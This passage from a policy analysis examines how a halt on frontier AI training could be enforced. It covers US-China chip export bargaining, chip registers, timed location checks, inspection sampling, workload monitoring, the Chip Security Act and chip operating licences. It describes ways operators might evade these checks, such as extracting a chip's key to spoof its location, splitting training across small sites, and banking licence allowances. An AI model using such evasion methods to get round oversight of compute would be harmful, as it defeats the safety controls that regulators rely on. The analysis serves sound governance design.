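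Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster, because BIS counts data centres together if they share workloads. The rule also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until about 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

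This brings export controls closer to what a halt would need, because a licence now depends partly on who uses a chip after it is installed. But the rule does not restrict American companies using the same building, and BIS relies on operators to know who their customers are.

Commerce did not want responsibility for the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The administration had been arguing about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List and that Commerce had not. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia over reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed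 executive whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China.

Trump treated the dispute as a choice between two acceptable policies. He told reporters that one side wanted good relations with Beijing and the other wanted a "blowup", according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Beijing complained that the rule broke the truce. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban end as scheduled on 27 November.

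Beijing announced on 24 November that it would extend its suspension of export controls on strategic metals to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that Beijing suspended only one of the original notice's two clauses. It kept the other, a ban on exports to American military users, throughout the truce. Like the American government, it bargained with some of its controls and kept others.

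Washington had not withdrawn the data-centre rule in return. But the day before, Nvidia had reinstated Huang, for whom Trump had lobbied, and that reassured Beijing about the president's position. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, but may have announced it early as a message to Trump. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch". Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing recognised that practices varied among American agencies and was being patient.

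By 6 December neither government had traded the data-centre rule for anything. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida later that month, and Trump had said on 20 November that his administration was discussing an agreement with China, without giving details. Lutnick faced a Senate subpoena if he did not agree to testify on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The licensing deadline for data centres falls more than a month after the truce expires, so negotiators could still bargain over how many licences BIS grants.

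### How well a trade explains each case

The table compares the controls that Washington relaxed or offered to relax, with the best alternative explanation for each decision.

| Control | Time before relaxation | What China did | Alternative explanation | Did the control return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban, 2018 | 3 months | Dropped the sorghum inquiry | ZTE paid and accepted monitors | No, but BIS kept a new ban in reserve |
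| Huawei listing, 2019 | 6 months, for some sales | Resumed trade talks | American suppliers were losing business | BIS tightened it in 2020 |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | 5 weeks | Issued more rare-earth licences | American software firms were losing business | No |
| H20 restriction, 2025 | 3 months | Issued more rare-earth licences | Belief in keeping China dependent; Nvidia's lobbying | No, but exporters still need a licence |
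| Affiliates Rule, 2025 | 6 weeks | Paused its October controls; bought soybeans | Exporters found ownership hard to check | Not before 10 January 2027 |

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest example of a chip rule being used as a bargaining chip in trade talks. BIS twice set the length of the rule's suspension to match the truce. It did not repeal the rule, as it could have if officials had decided it was a mistake. Nor did it use the year to study exporters' comments and rewrite the rule, as it could have if exporters had needed more time to trace ownership. The software restriction is nearly as clear an example, since officials imposed it during the dispute and withdrew it after the London talks.

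Trump ordered ZTE's rescue before the company had agreed to any of his terms, so the settlement looks more like a condition added to a decision he had already made than a routine settlement. The routine explanation is still stronger than it first appears, because companies that break export rules often settle, and ZTE's second settlement was harsher than its first. Trump relaxed the penalty as a favour to another leader, and there is little evidence that the United States got much from China in return. For Huawei, a trade was certainly discussed but only partly carried out. For the H20, the change of policy and the bargain both favoured the same decision, and there is no good way to tell which mattered more.

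Some controls lapsed without any foreign government offering a concession. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across much of the world. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne, billions of dollars' worth of chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The delay over Megaspeed also looks like weak enforcement. A halt could fail in the same way, with no negotiation to alert outsiders.

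The November rule is more likely a response to the Nvidia scandal than a bargaining chip, although Trump had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings with Chinese leaders. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections had also strengthened those who wanted tighter controls. The rule could still be traded away later. BIS seems to have written the Affiliates Rule to close a loophole, but Trump suspended it six weeks later.

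### Controls that Washington kept

The US government also refused to trade some controls. The most important is its ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might allow a weakened version, and before the Busan meeting he said he would discuss Blackwell with Xi. Afterwards he said the subject had not come up, and a few days later he said only Americans should have the most advanced chips. The January 2026 rule eased controls only on chips up to the H200. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said of sales to China: "We want only older chips, and we don't mind if none go" (AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026)).

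Washington also kept its main limits on chipmaking equipment, introduced in 2022. In June 2026, during the truce, the Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson demanded that Washington correct its "wrong practices" but announced no countermeasure, as Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports. The truce evidently left room for some tightening, and China did not use its minerals as leverage every time it objected.

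These cases count against the view that the administration would sell or trade any restriction, and they are what defenders of flexible controls would expect. A government that gives up secondary rules to get rare earths flowing, while withholding its best chips and the machines that make them, may be bargaining well. Bessent made roughly this argument when he said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But officials choose which rules are secondary during the negotiation, and BIS did not describe the Affiliates Rule as dispensable when it issued the rule.

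### When a control was exchanged

Age is the most visible difference between the controls that officials exchanged and those they kept. The ZTE ban was a month old when Trump intervened, and the software restriction, the H20 restriction and the Affiliates Rule had been in force for about three months or less. The limits on chipmaking equipment and the best chips were three years old by the time of the Busan meeting. The H200 is an exception, because its sale required relaxing a limit from 2022, but Trump took a share of the revenue in return, and it is unclear what Xi gave. A recent control is easy to lift because companies have not yet rearranged their business around it and few officials have built careers on enforcing it, so a halt would probably be most vulnerable in its first months.

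In each case the executive could relax the control alone, within days and without a vote. That made an exchange possible but doesn't explain why one happened, because the executive had the same power over Blackwell. Pressure explains more, since Chinese officials could stop American car factories within weeks by delaying magnet licences, and everyone would know why. If a listed company's subsidiary bought American chips, the harm might take years to appear, and people might never trace it to the suspended rule. A halt would have the same weakness, because its benefit is a disaster that doesn't occur, while the damage from a minerals embargo appears in the next month's production figures. The ZTE case suggests that strong pressure is not always necessary, since Xi needed only to ask.

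Controls were also easier to trade away when a president could drop them without appearing to weaken the country. Trump could describe the H20 as obsolete and the Affiliates Rule as a matter for lawyers, but he had publicly presented Blackwell as a source of American superiority, which helped protect the controls on it. A halt would lack that protection because it would also hold back American companies, and a president who relaxed it could say he was restoring their lead.

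Finally, the governments suspended the Affiliates Rule only until the truce expired, which made it easier to trade again. Each time the truce comes up for renewal, Beijing can ask to keep the rule suspended, and restoring it would look like an American breach. Washington traded the rule for a year of calm in November 2025, and a year later traded it again for two more months.

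## Tracking chips and checking what they compute

BIS had to publish a notice each time it suspended the Affiliates Rule, so anyone could see that the control was no longer in force. A government could relax a halt less visibly by keeping the rules but no longer looking for missing chips. The designer of a halt therefore has to decide how officials will learn where chips are and what they compute, and who else will have that information.

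Tracking chips and checking their use involves five stages. A registrar records each chip at the factory, and sellers report every later transfer. Servers then confirm the chip's location at intervals, inspectors compare a sample of chips with the register, and someone checks whether the chips are being used for permitted work.

### Registering chips and recording sales

A register has to start at the factory, because nobody will know to look for a chip that leaves unrecorded. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register based on Nvidia's sales would have missed all of them. The registrar would need TSMC's own records of how many wafers it processed, how many chips each wafer carried and what share of them worked. If the factory made more working chips than it registered, officials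 could ask about the difference before the chips left Taiwan.

Later sales are harder to follow. AI Frontiers describes a New York Times report about a Shenzhen market vendor arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent $300 million of AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged the smuggling at the December hearing.

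Chinese companies obtained over $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. At that rate, smugglers would move $8 billion of chips in two years, or about 270,000 chips at $30,000 each. The separate estimate of 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 is higher but of the same order of magnitude.

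A register could make these schemes harder by keeping each chip on the seller's account until the buyer confirms receipt. If a shell company then disappeared, its chips would still be registered to a named owner, and the seller would have a reason to check its customers.

Sales records would not reveal a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia, because the owner is lawful and the chips are where they should be. The Institute for Progress forecasts that renting will matter far more than smuggling. The register would therefore have to list the customers who use each chip as well as its owner. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, firms that rent out AI chips, for their customers' names and needs before it allocates any chips to them.

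### What a timed reply proves

To confirm a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has worked on the method, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that the delay lets officials rule out places too far away for the signal to have travelled there and back in that time. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

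A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 ms, the chip is within about 500 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 ms. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that an unexpectedly large area of possible locations is itself suspicious.

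A well-funded cheat could keep the chip up to 750 km away, beyond the 500 km limit, because radio and laser links through the air carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. In ordinary use, the chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

One server can only place the chip within a circle, and a circle with a 500 km radius covers an area larger than France. Using several servers narrows the location to the area where their circles overlap. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would need only a firmware update because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not near a border.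 CSET's best case is about 20 miles, roughly the distance from central Hong Kong to Shenzhen, so the method could not reliably show whether the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had crossed into mainland China.

The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone with physical access extracted the key, they could put it in another machine near the landmark. That machine would reply on time while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. They re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

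A timed reply doesn't show who is using the chip or what for. If a chip sends no reply, it may have been stolen, or the data centre may have lost its connection. Some lawful sites also keep their chips off the internet for security, and officials would have to check those in person.

Nvidia already runs a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which combines data from servers with communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia introduced it as an option in 2025 and announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that BIS audits use its records. That is a small number compared with a world stock equivalent to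 20 million H100s. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to operators that refuse (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The signed reports work only on Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation, not on the H200.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can start without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips between visits. They could not count every chip in the world, but they could learn a good deal from a sample.

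Suppose 1 per cent of the chips on a register are not where they should be. Each chip an inspector picks at random has a 99 per cent chance of being present. The chance that 300 picks are all present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A sample of 300 works about as well for 20 million chips as for 100,000. The required sample is roughly three divided by the missing share, so inspectors would need about 3,000 picks to detect a shortfall of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence.

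The calculation assumes that inspectors draw individual chips from the whole register. They may prefer to visit a few sites and check several chips at each, which is cheaper but can be much less likely to detect missing chips. If one of 100 equal-sized sites has lost all its chips, 1 per cent of the register is missing, as before. Inspectors who choose 30 sites and check ten chips at each still check 300 chips, but they have only a 30 per cent chance of visiting the empty site.

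The operator must also be unable to predict which chips will be drawn or to bring in borrowed chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require short notice, which would give an operator time to rearrange the evidence. Inspectors also need serial numbers that are hard to forge, and they must be able to tell when a chip is missing. An operator may claim that a missing chip burned out, so a halt would need rules requiring operators to keep broken chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

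Even a well-run sample finds a problem but doesn't show how large it is. In the example, a sample of 300 would turn up three gaps on average, and the inspectors would then have to count whole sites. One per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, which is a lot of computing power.

Inspectors draw their sample from the register, so sampling cannot detect unregistered chips. Inspectors can discover that smugglers have taken registered chips, because those chips will be gone when they check. They would not have discovered the chips that Huawei allegedly ordered through front companies, which would never have been registered under Huawei's name or as AI chips, or chips that a country makes in its own factories without declaring them. A perfect inspection result therefore shows only that the register is accurate for the chips on it, and officials need the factory records to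 judge how many chips were left off.

### Checking what the chips do

Officials would only need to know where chips are to enforce a halt that switched off every large data centre. If a halt let companies keep running existing models but stopped them training new ones, officials would also have to tell training from other work.

Ansari finds that the easiest sources of information already exist. Cloud companies record which chips a customer rents and for how long for billing, but these records don't cover companies that own their chips. Electricity meters show when a site draws high power for weeks, as it does during a large training run. However, climate models and other heavy computing can produce similar readings, and no published study has measured how often power data would raise a false alarm.

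Software can combine these signals. In tests that Ansari describes, it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But forbidden runs would be rare, so most of the workloads it flagged could be permitted ones. If 10 workloads in 1,000 were forbidden and the software erred 5 per cent of the time in each direction, it would flag nine or ten forbidden workloads and about 50 permitted ones. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

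Scher and Thiergart discuss a stricter method, compute accounting, in which the operator has to explain how it used its chips' time. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site can perform about 10²⁴ operations a month, which is the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a training run. If the operator can prove what it did with 90 per cent of the hours, the rest would cover only a tenth of such a run. Inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across months and sites, because ten such months at one site, or one month at ten such sites, would be enough for a full run.

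Inspectors could test the operator's account by repeating some of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need the company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Two rival states would also need a data centre that both trusted not to leak those secrets.

Another approach is to limit the network connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to anything else. The group could send text to users but could not exchange with other groups the large updates that training normally requires. Inspectors would check cables and network equipment without needing to see any code.

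Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the firmware. More secure designs put counting circuits throughout the chip, or add a separate processor in a sealed case that monitors all the data going in and out. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the sealed processor within two years and attach it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering as having no working prototype.

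| Method | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Ready for large sites | Low: shows electricity use | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Cloud billing records | Ready | Moderate: shows customers and chip-hours | Leaves out privately owned clusters |
| Workload classification | Ready where operators cooperate | Moderate: shows network and chip activity | Untested against disguise |
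| Limits on network links | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Moderate: requires access to the site | Some training methods exchange little data |
| Repeating declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | High: exposes code and data | Few companies or states would agree |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | Low for a simple count, high for a sealed processor | Owners may tamper with it |

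The methods ready now can show that a site is large and busy, and often who is paying for it, but they give only weak evidence of what an uncooperative operator is computing. In its first years, a halt would probably have to rely on people at the sites and on rules simple enough for them to check. It is much easier to confirm that a building is switched off than that it is running only approved programs.

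### Training spread over many small sites

Most of these methods work best on big clusters, which are hard to hide. Newer techniques let groups of chips work separately and exchange compressed updates occasionally, so a developer could split a training run across many places. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a wealthy developer trying to evade regulation this way over ordinary internet connections. The simulated developer could exceed the limits in existing laws and in MIRI's draft treaty without building any cluster large enough to require registration. Rahman works at MIRI, so this criticism of the treaty comes from inside the institute.

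Hiding a training run by spreading it across more sites makes it less efficient, and this penalty rises steeply for the largest runs. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments that were smaller than some of the runs it models, although Rahman thinks its assumptions mostly understate how well the techniques would work.

These results weaken the case for enforcing a halt by searching for large buildings with satellites and electricity data. They also weaken limits on network links, which would probably have to be tighter than in Scher and Thiergart's example. But they strengthen the case for tracking chips, since a developer who uses many small sites still has to get thousands of chips. Rahman recommends chip tracking along with forensic accounting, protection for whistleblowers, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. However, inspectors would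 have to watch many more places, including university laboratories and small companies that pose little danger.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to passing a law on the first part of this procedure. The most recent full text of the Chip Security Act is in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered in June for the annual defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the text since.

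Under this text, the Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days on ways to detect diverted chips, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. Exported AI chips would then need a "chip security mechanism". Commerce could accept visits to count the chips, a reliable company's formal statement that it still has them all, timed location checks, or another method that gives similar confidence. It could vary the requirements by region and company.

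Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user, and require manufacturers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. This record would be close to the register a halt needs, but the text allows Commerce to create it without requiring it to. The final rule "may" make companies tell BIS when a check fails. An earlier version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required every exported chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location.

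Tracking built under the law would not deliver a halt by itself. It could show officials that a cluster had moved, but they would need other powers to stop it. The law does not direct Commerce to require anything that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, while geofencing would stop it working outside a permitted area. The law also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States, and it does not require checks on what a chip computes.

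The Chip Security Act cannot be read as an instruction to require kill switches, but it does not explicitly forbid them, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates this by describing it as an explicit ban. Companies and foreign buyers may reasonably worry that officials would later add a kill switch to an existing tracking system. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in the wrong place.

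The commerce secretary could waive any of the requirements after finding, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but would not have to approve the waiver. The text also invites Commerce to recommend easier export rules for chips with security mechanisms. This gives companies a sensible incentive to adopt tracking, but better information about chips could then lead to more exports.

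### Who holds the records

TSMC knows how many AI chips it makes, and the companies that design the chips know who the first buyers are. Both have reasons to keep this information secret, because it would show competitors their production problems and best customers. Distributors have the records of later sales, and some of them profit from not asking where the chips are going.

Nvidia is becoming the main holder of location data for its own chips. It can do the technical work better than BIS, which Lohn described as underfunded, and it can refuse to supply customers that do not cooperate. But its revenue depends on those customers, and until recently it opposed tighter controls. It announced its new requirements days before Huang was due to testify. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia privately assured a congressman that tracking was feasible but never put this in writing. A company could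 relax its requirements again once Congress lost interest.

Inspection results would belong to whichever government sent the inspectors, and the host government could delay their visas or limit them to certain rooms. The cloud companies and developers that a halt would restrict would naturally hold the evidence about workloads.

Officials could weaken the system at any of these points without changing the halt. For example, they could delay publishing a report of missing chips until after a summit. The Chip Security Act would give companies "reasonable time" to repair a tracking mechanism before they had to report a failure. That is fair to honest operators, but officials could stretch it from days to months. They could also count a chip as confirmed if it had replied once in the past year.

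Governments could also trade information, or a promise not to collect it. In return for mineral exports, Washington might agree to inspect Chinese-owned data centres abroad less often, or drop an investigation into a company like Megaspeed. No such deal is on record. One would be harder to notice than the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, because BIS would not have to publish anything and every rule would remain in force. Even if tracking worked well, a government could withhold evidence of a violation to use as leverage in a later negotiation.

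### Making the records hard to hide or change

The easiest protection would be for the registrar to publish each month how many chips it had registered in each country, how many it had confirmed and how many it could not account for. If it also published its definitions, outsiders would notice if the deadline for a chip to reply were extended from seven days to 90. The totals would reveal little about individual companies, except in countries with only one or two large data centres. For those, the registrar could publish a combined figure covering several countries.

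Publishing the full register would be a mistake because it would show thieves and foreign armed forces where the world's AI data centres are, and tell every developer how much computing power its rivals had. The Chip Security Act goes far towards secrecy by extending ECRA's confidentiality rules to the tracking records. Congressional committees could still ask for the records, but the public would see them only if a committee chose to release them, as one did with the licensing figures in November.

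A body outside the departments that negotiate on trade could protect the register's details without publishing them, by holding a complete copy and receiving new data at the same time as BIS. The registrar could also publish a cryptographic hash of the register every day, a short code calculated from the whole file. Nobody can work out the register from the code, but if an official later alters an entry, the file no longer produces the same code. This would expose tampering with old records, but it would not reveal a chip that a factory never reported or an entry that was false when first recorded.

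More copies also mean more places to steal the data from. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the tracking mechanisms in the 2025 bill could give attackers a new way in. Chinese officials have similarly warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. The risk is modest for a location check, which the Heritage Foundation notes can work without sending any other data, but much greater for a sealed processor that can monitor everything a chip does.

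Automatic reporting would stop officials from choosing when to disclose a problem. If a chip missed its checks for a fixed period, the system would notify BIS, the independent custodian and the relevant congressional committees at the same time. But if one chip in 1,000 failed to reply on a given day for innocent reasons, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and people would soon ignore them. So the system would need a grace period and a minimum number of missing chips before it sent an alert. Those settings should be public and hard to change, because officials could otherwise use them to hide violations.

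A record of who uses each chip would also let a government watch companies, universities and political opponents who had done nothing wrong. The designer can reduce this risk by collecting only what the halt needs. The detailed records could leave out small users, although Rahman's work suggests that the threshold for inclusion would have to be low. For most chips, the custodian could hold only the location and owner, and inspectors could ask for customer names or code only when they found a discrepancy in the chip-hours.

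Some evidence doesn't depend on the register. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well, and both have strong precedents in other fields. An engineer who knows about a hidden training run can report it even if the chips are unregistered and the official in charge of tracking would prefer not to know. Whistleblowers would need legal protection and a place to report outside the agency that might be hiding the violation.

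## Granting and withholding permission to compute

Once officials know that a chip is missing or doing forbidden work, they need a way to stop it. One way would be to build an operating licence into the chip. A simpler way is to cut off the electricity.

### How an operating licence works

An operating licence unlocks a chip for a limited amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares it to a temporary password. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design.

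In that design, a chip starts up with an allowance of zero. A small circuit in the chip generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the body that grants licences. If that body agrees, it uses a secret key to sign a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the allowance, which falls with every operation the chip performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function the chip cannot work without until the owner obtains another licence.

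Because the random number changes every time, an owner cannot reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip. The chip can check a signature but does not contain the key that produces one, so taking it apart does not help a thief forge licences. The chip doesn't have to be online, since someone can carry the number out and the licence back on a storage device. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that smugglers unplug and ship abroad arrives without permission to run.

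The design relies on expiry because a command to stop might never arrive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Expiry also makes missing chips less of a worry, because they soon become useless without new licences.

A chip whose permission to compute has expired could slow down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance, giving an honest operator time to save its work. If all of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents slowed to 1 per cent, they would still have the combined speed of 200,000 H100s, although a developer would struggle to use so many slow chips for one training run.

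An allowance measured in operations also has no fixed end date. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²¹ in 30 days, so a licence meant to last 30 days could grant that amount. But an owner who expected a halt could leave some chips idle beforehand and use their allowances during the halt. To prevent this, the chip would also need a secure clock and an expiry date for any unused allowance.

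### Old chips, new chips and the years between

The quickest way to introduce licences would be to change a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages it. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips could support this within a year if they had a few common security features, which the H100 appears to have. Nvidia would have to cooperate, because its chips accept only firmware it has signed. A skilled attacker with the right equipment might bypass the licensing on a single chip, but doing so reliably on thousands would be much harder. In April 2026 Ansari thought that engineers could soon build a basic version using existing security features, but that a version able to resist a hostile state still needed research.

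Petrie's built-in off-switch would be harder to defeat. Designers would scatter thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without breaking the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100, but designers cannot add them to chips already made.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adding this kind of hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip companies started now, the changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing at its recent pace. If a halt also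 limited chip production, the older chips without off-switches would matter for longer.

### Putting the rules inside the chip

A simple licence either allows all work on a chip or blocks all of it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would allow some kinds of work and block others. Petrie and colleagues would do this with a "guarantee" processor sealed in a case with the AI chip, like the one proposed for counting operations. Trying to open the case would wipe the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

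The guarantee processor could enforce a limit on training. It would label each intermediate result with the number of operations used to produce it and pass both to the next chip, so splitting a run across many chips would not reset the count. Governments could change the limit through a signed update, and a chip would lock if its owner failed to install the update in time.

The processor cannot detect what people will do with the results. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. This is less of a problem for a halt, which restricts how much training people do regardless of their motives.

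A locked FlexHEG chip could also keep a few basic permissions, such as running in a small cluster or running a model that governments had already approved as safe. A hospital that relied on such a model could then keep using it. But engineers could not easily correct a mistake in those permissions later, and an approved model may turn out to be harmful.

FlexHEG remains a research proposal. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. According to an undated forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the work received about $4 million and produced an early prototype in November 2024, but no project was still active when the post appeared. The post attributes this to a lack of commercial incentives, since hardware security is expensive to develop and brings in little revenue.

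### Cutting the power

Governments could switch off today's data centres without any new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as the last resort when inspectors cannot establish what a site is computing. If all the chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to each building from a single point, and inspectors can confirm that the power stays off. Inspectors would need access to the buildings, because many data centres have their own generators and could keep running without the grid.

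Officials could not enforce a halt on chips they cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

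Cutting power to a data center stops everything running there, including models that hospitals and businesses use, so a government would be reluctant to do it for long. A halt in the next few years would probably have to combine power cuts at the most worrying sites with inspections at the rest, while licensed chips gradually replaced the old ones.

### How fast a halt would take effect

Licence length determines how quickly a halt takes effect. Suppose licences last 30 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly through the month. When the licensing body stops signing, half the chips stop within 15 days and all of them within 30. In general, if licences last *L* days, the share of chips that have stopped after *t* days is *t* ÷ *L*.

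The remaining chips could still do a lot of training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The table assumes that the operator keeps using each chip until its licence runs out.

| Licence length | Half the chips stopped | All stopped | Operations after the decision to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
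| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

With 30-day licences, the cluster could perform enough operations after the decision to halt to reach five times the EU's threshold for extra duties on developers. Even with one-day licences, it would exceed the 10²⁴ operations that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run. If the operator heard about the halt in advance and renewed every licence the day before, these figures would double. The licensing body should therefore refuse early renewals.

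If licences lasted only a day, a day-long fault in the licensing system would shut down every chip it covered. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that engineers have time to restore communications or deliver licences another way.

Short licences would also force the licensing body to automate signing, since renewing licences daily for 20 million chips means issuing at least 20 million a day. Chips would then keep running until an official told the software to stop signing, and that official could delay. To prevent such a delay from keeping chips running, the software's authority to sign could expire every week unless the people responsible renewed it. Longer licences would weaken a halt, so a change in length should need the same approval as an exemption.

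### Who holds the signing key

Petrie does not specify how the licensing body would make its decisions, but for a halt this is the central choice. Anyone who controls the signing key can permit all the training a halt is meant to stop. If one government holds the key, a company that wants an exemption has to persuade only that government, as Nvidia did with the H20 and H200. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never run again.

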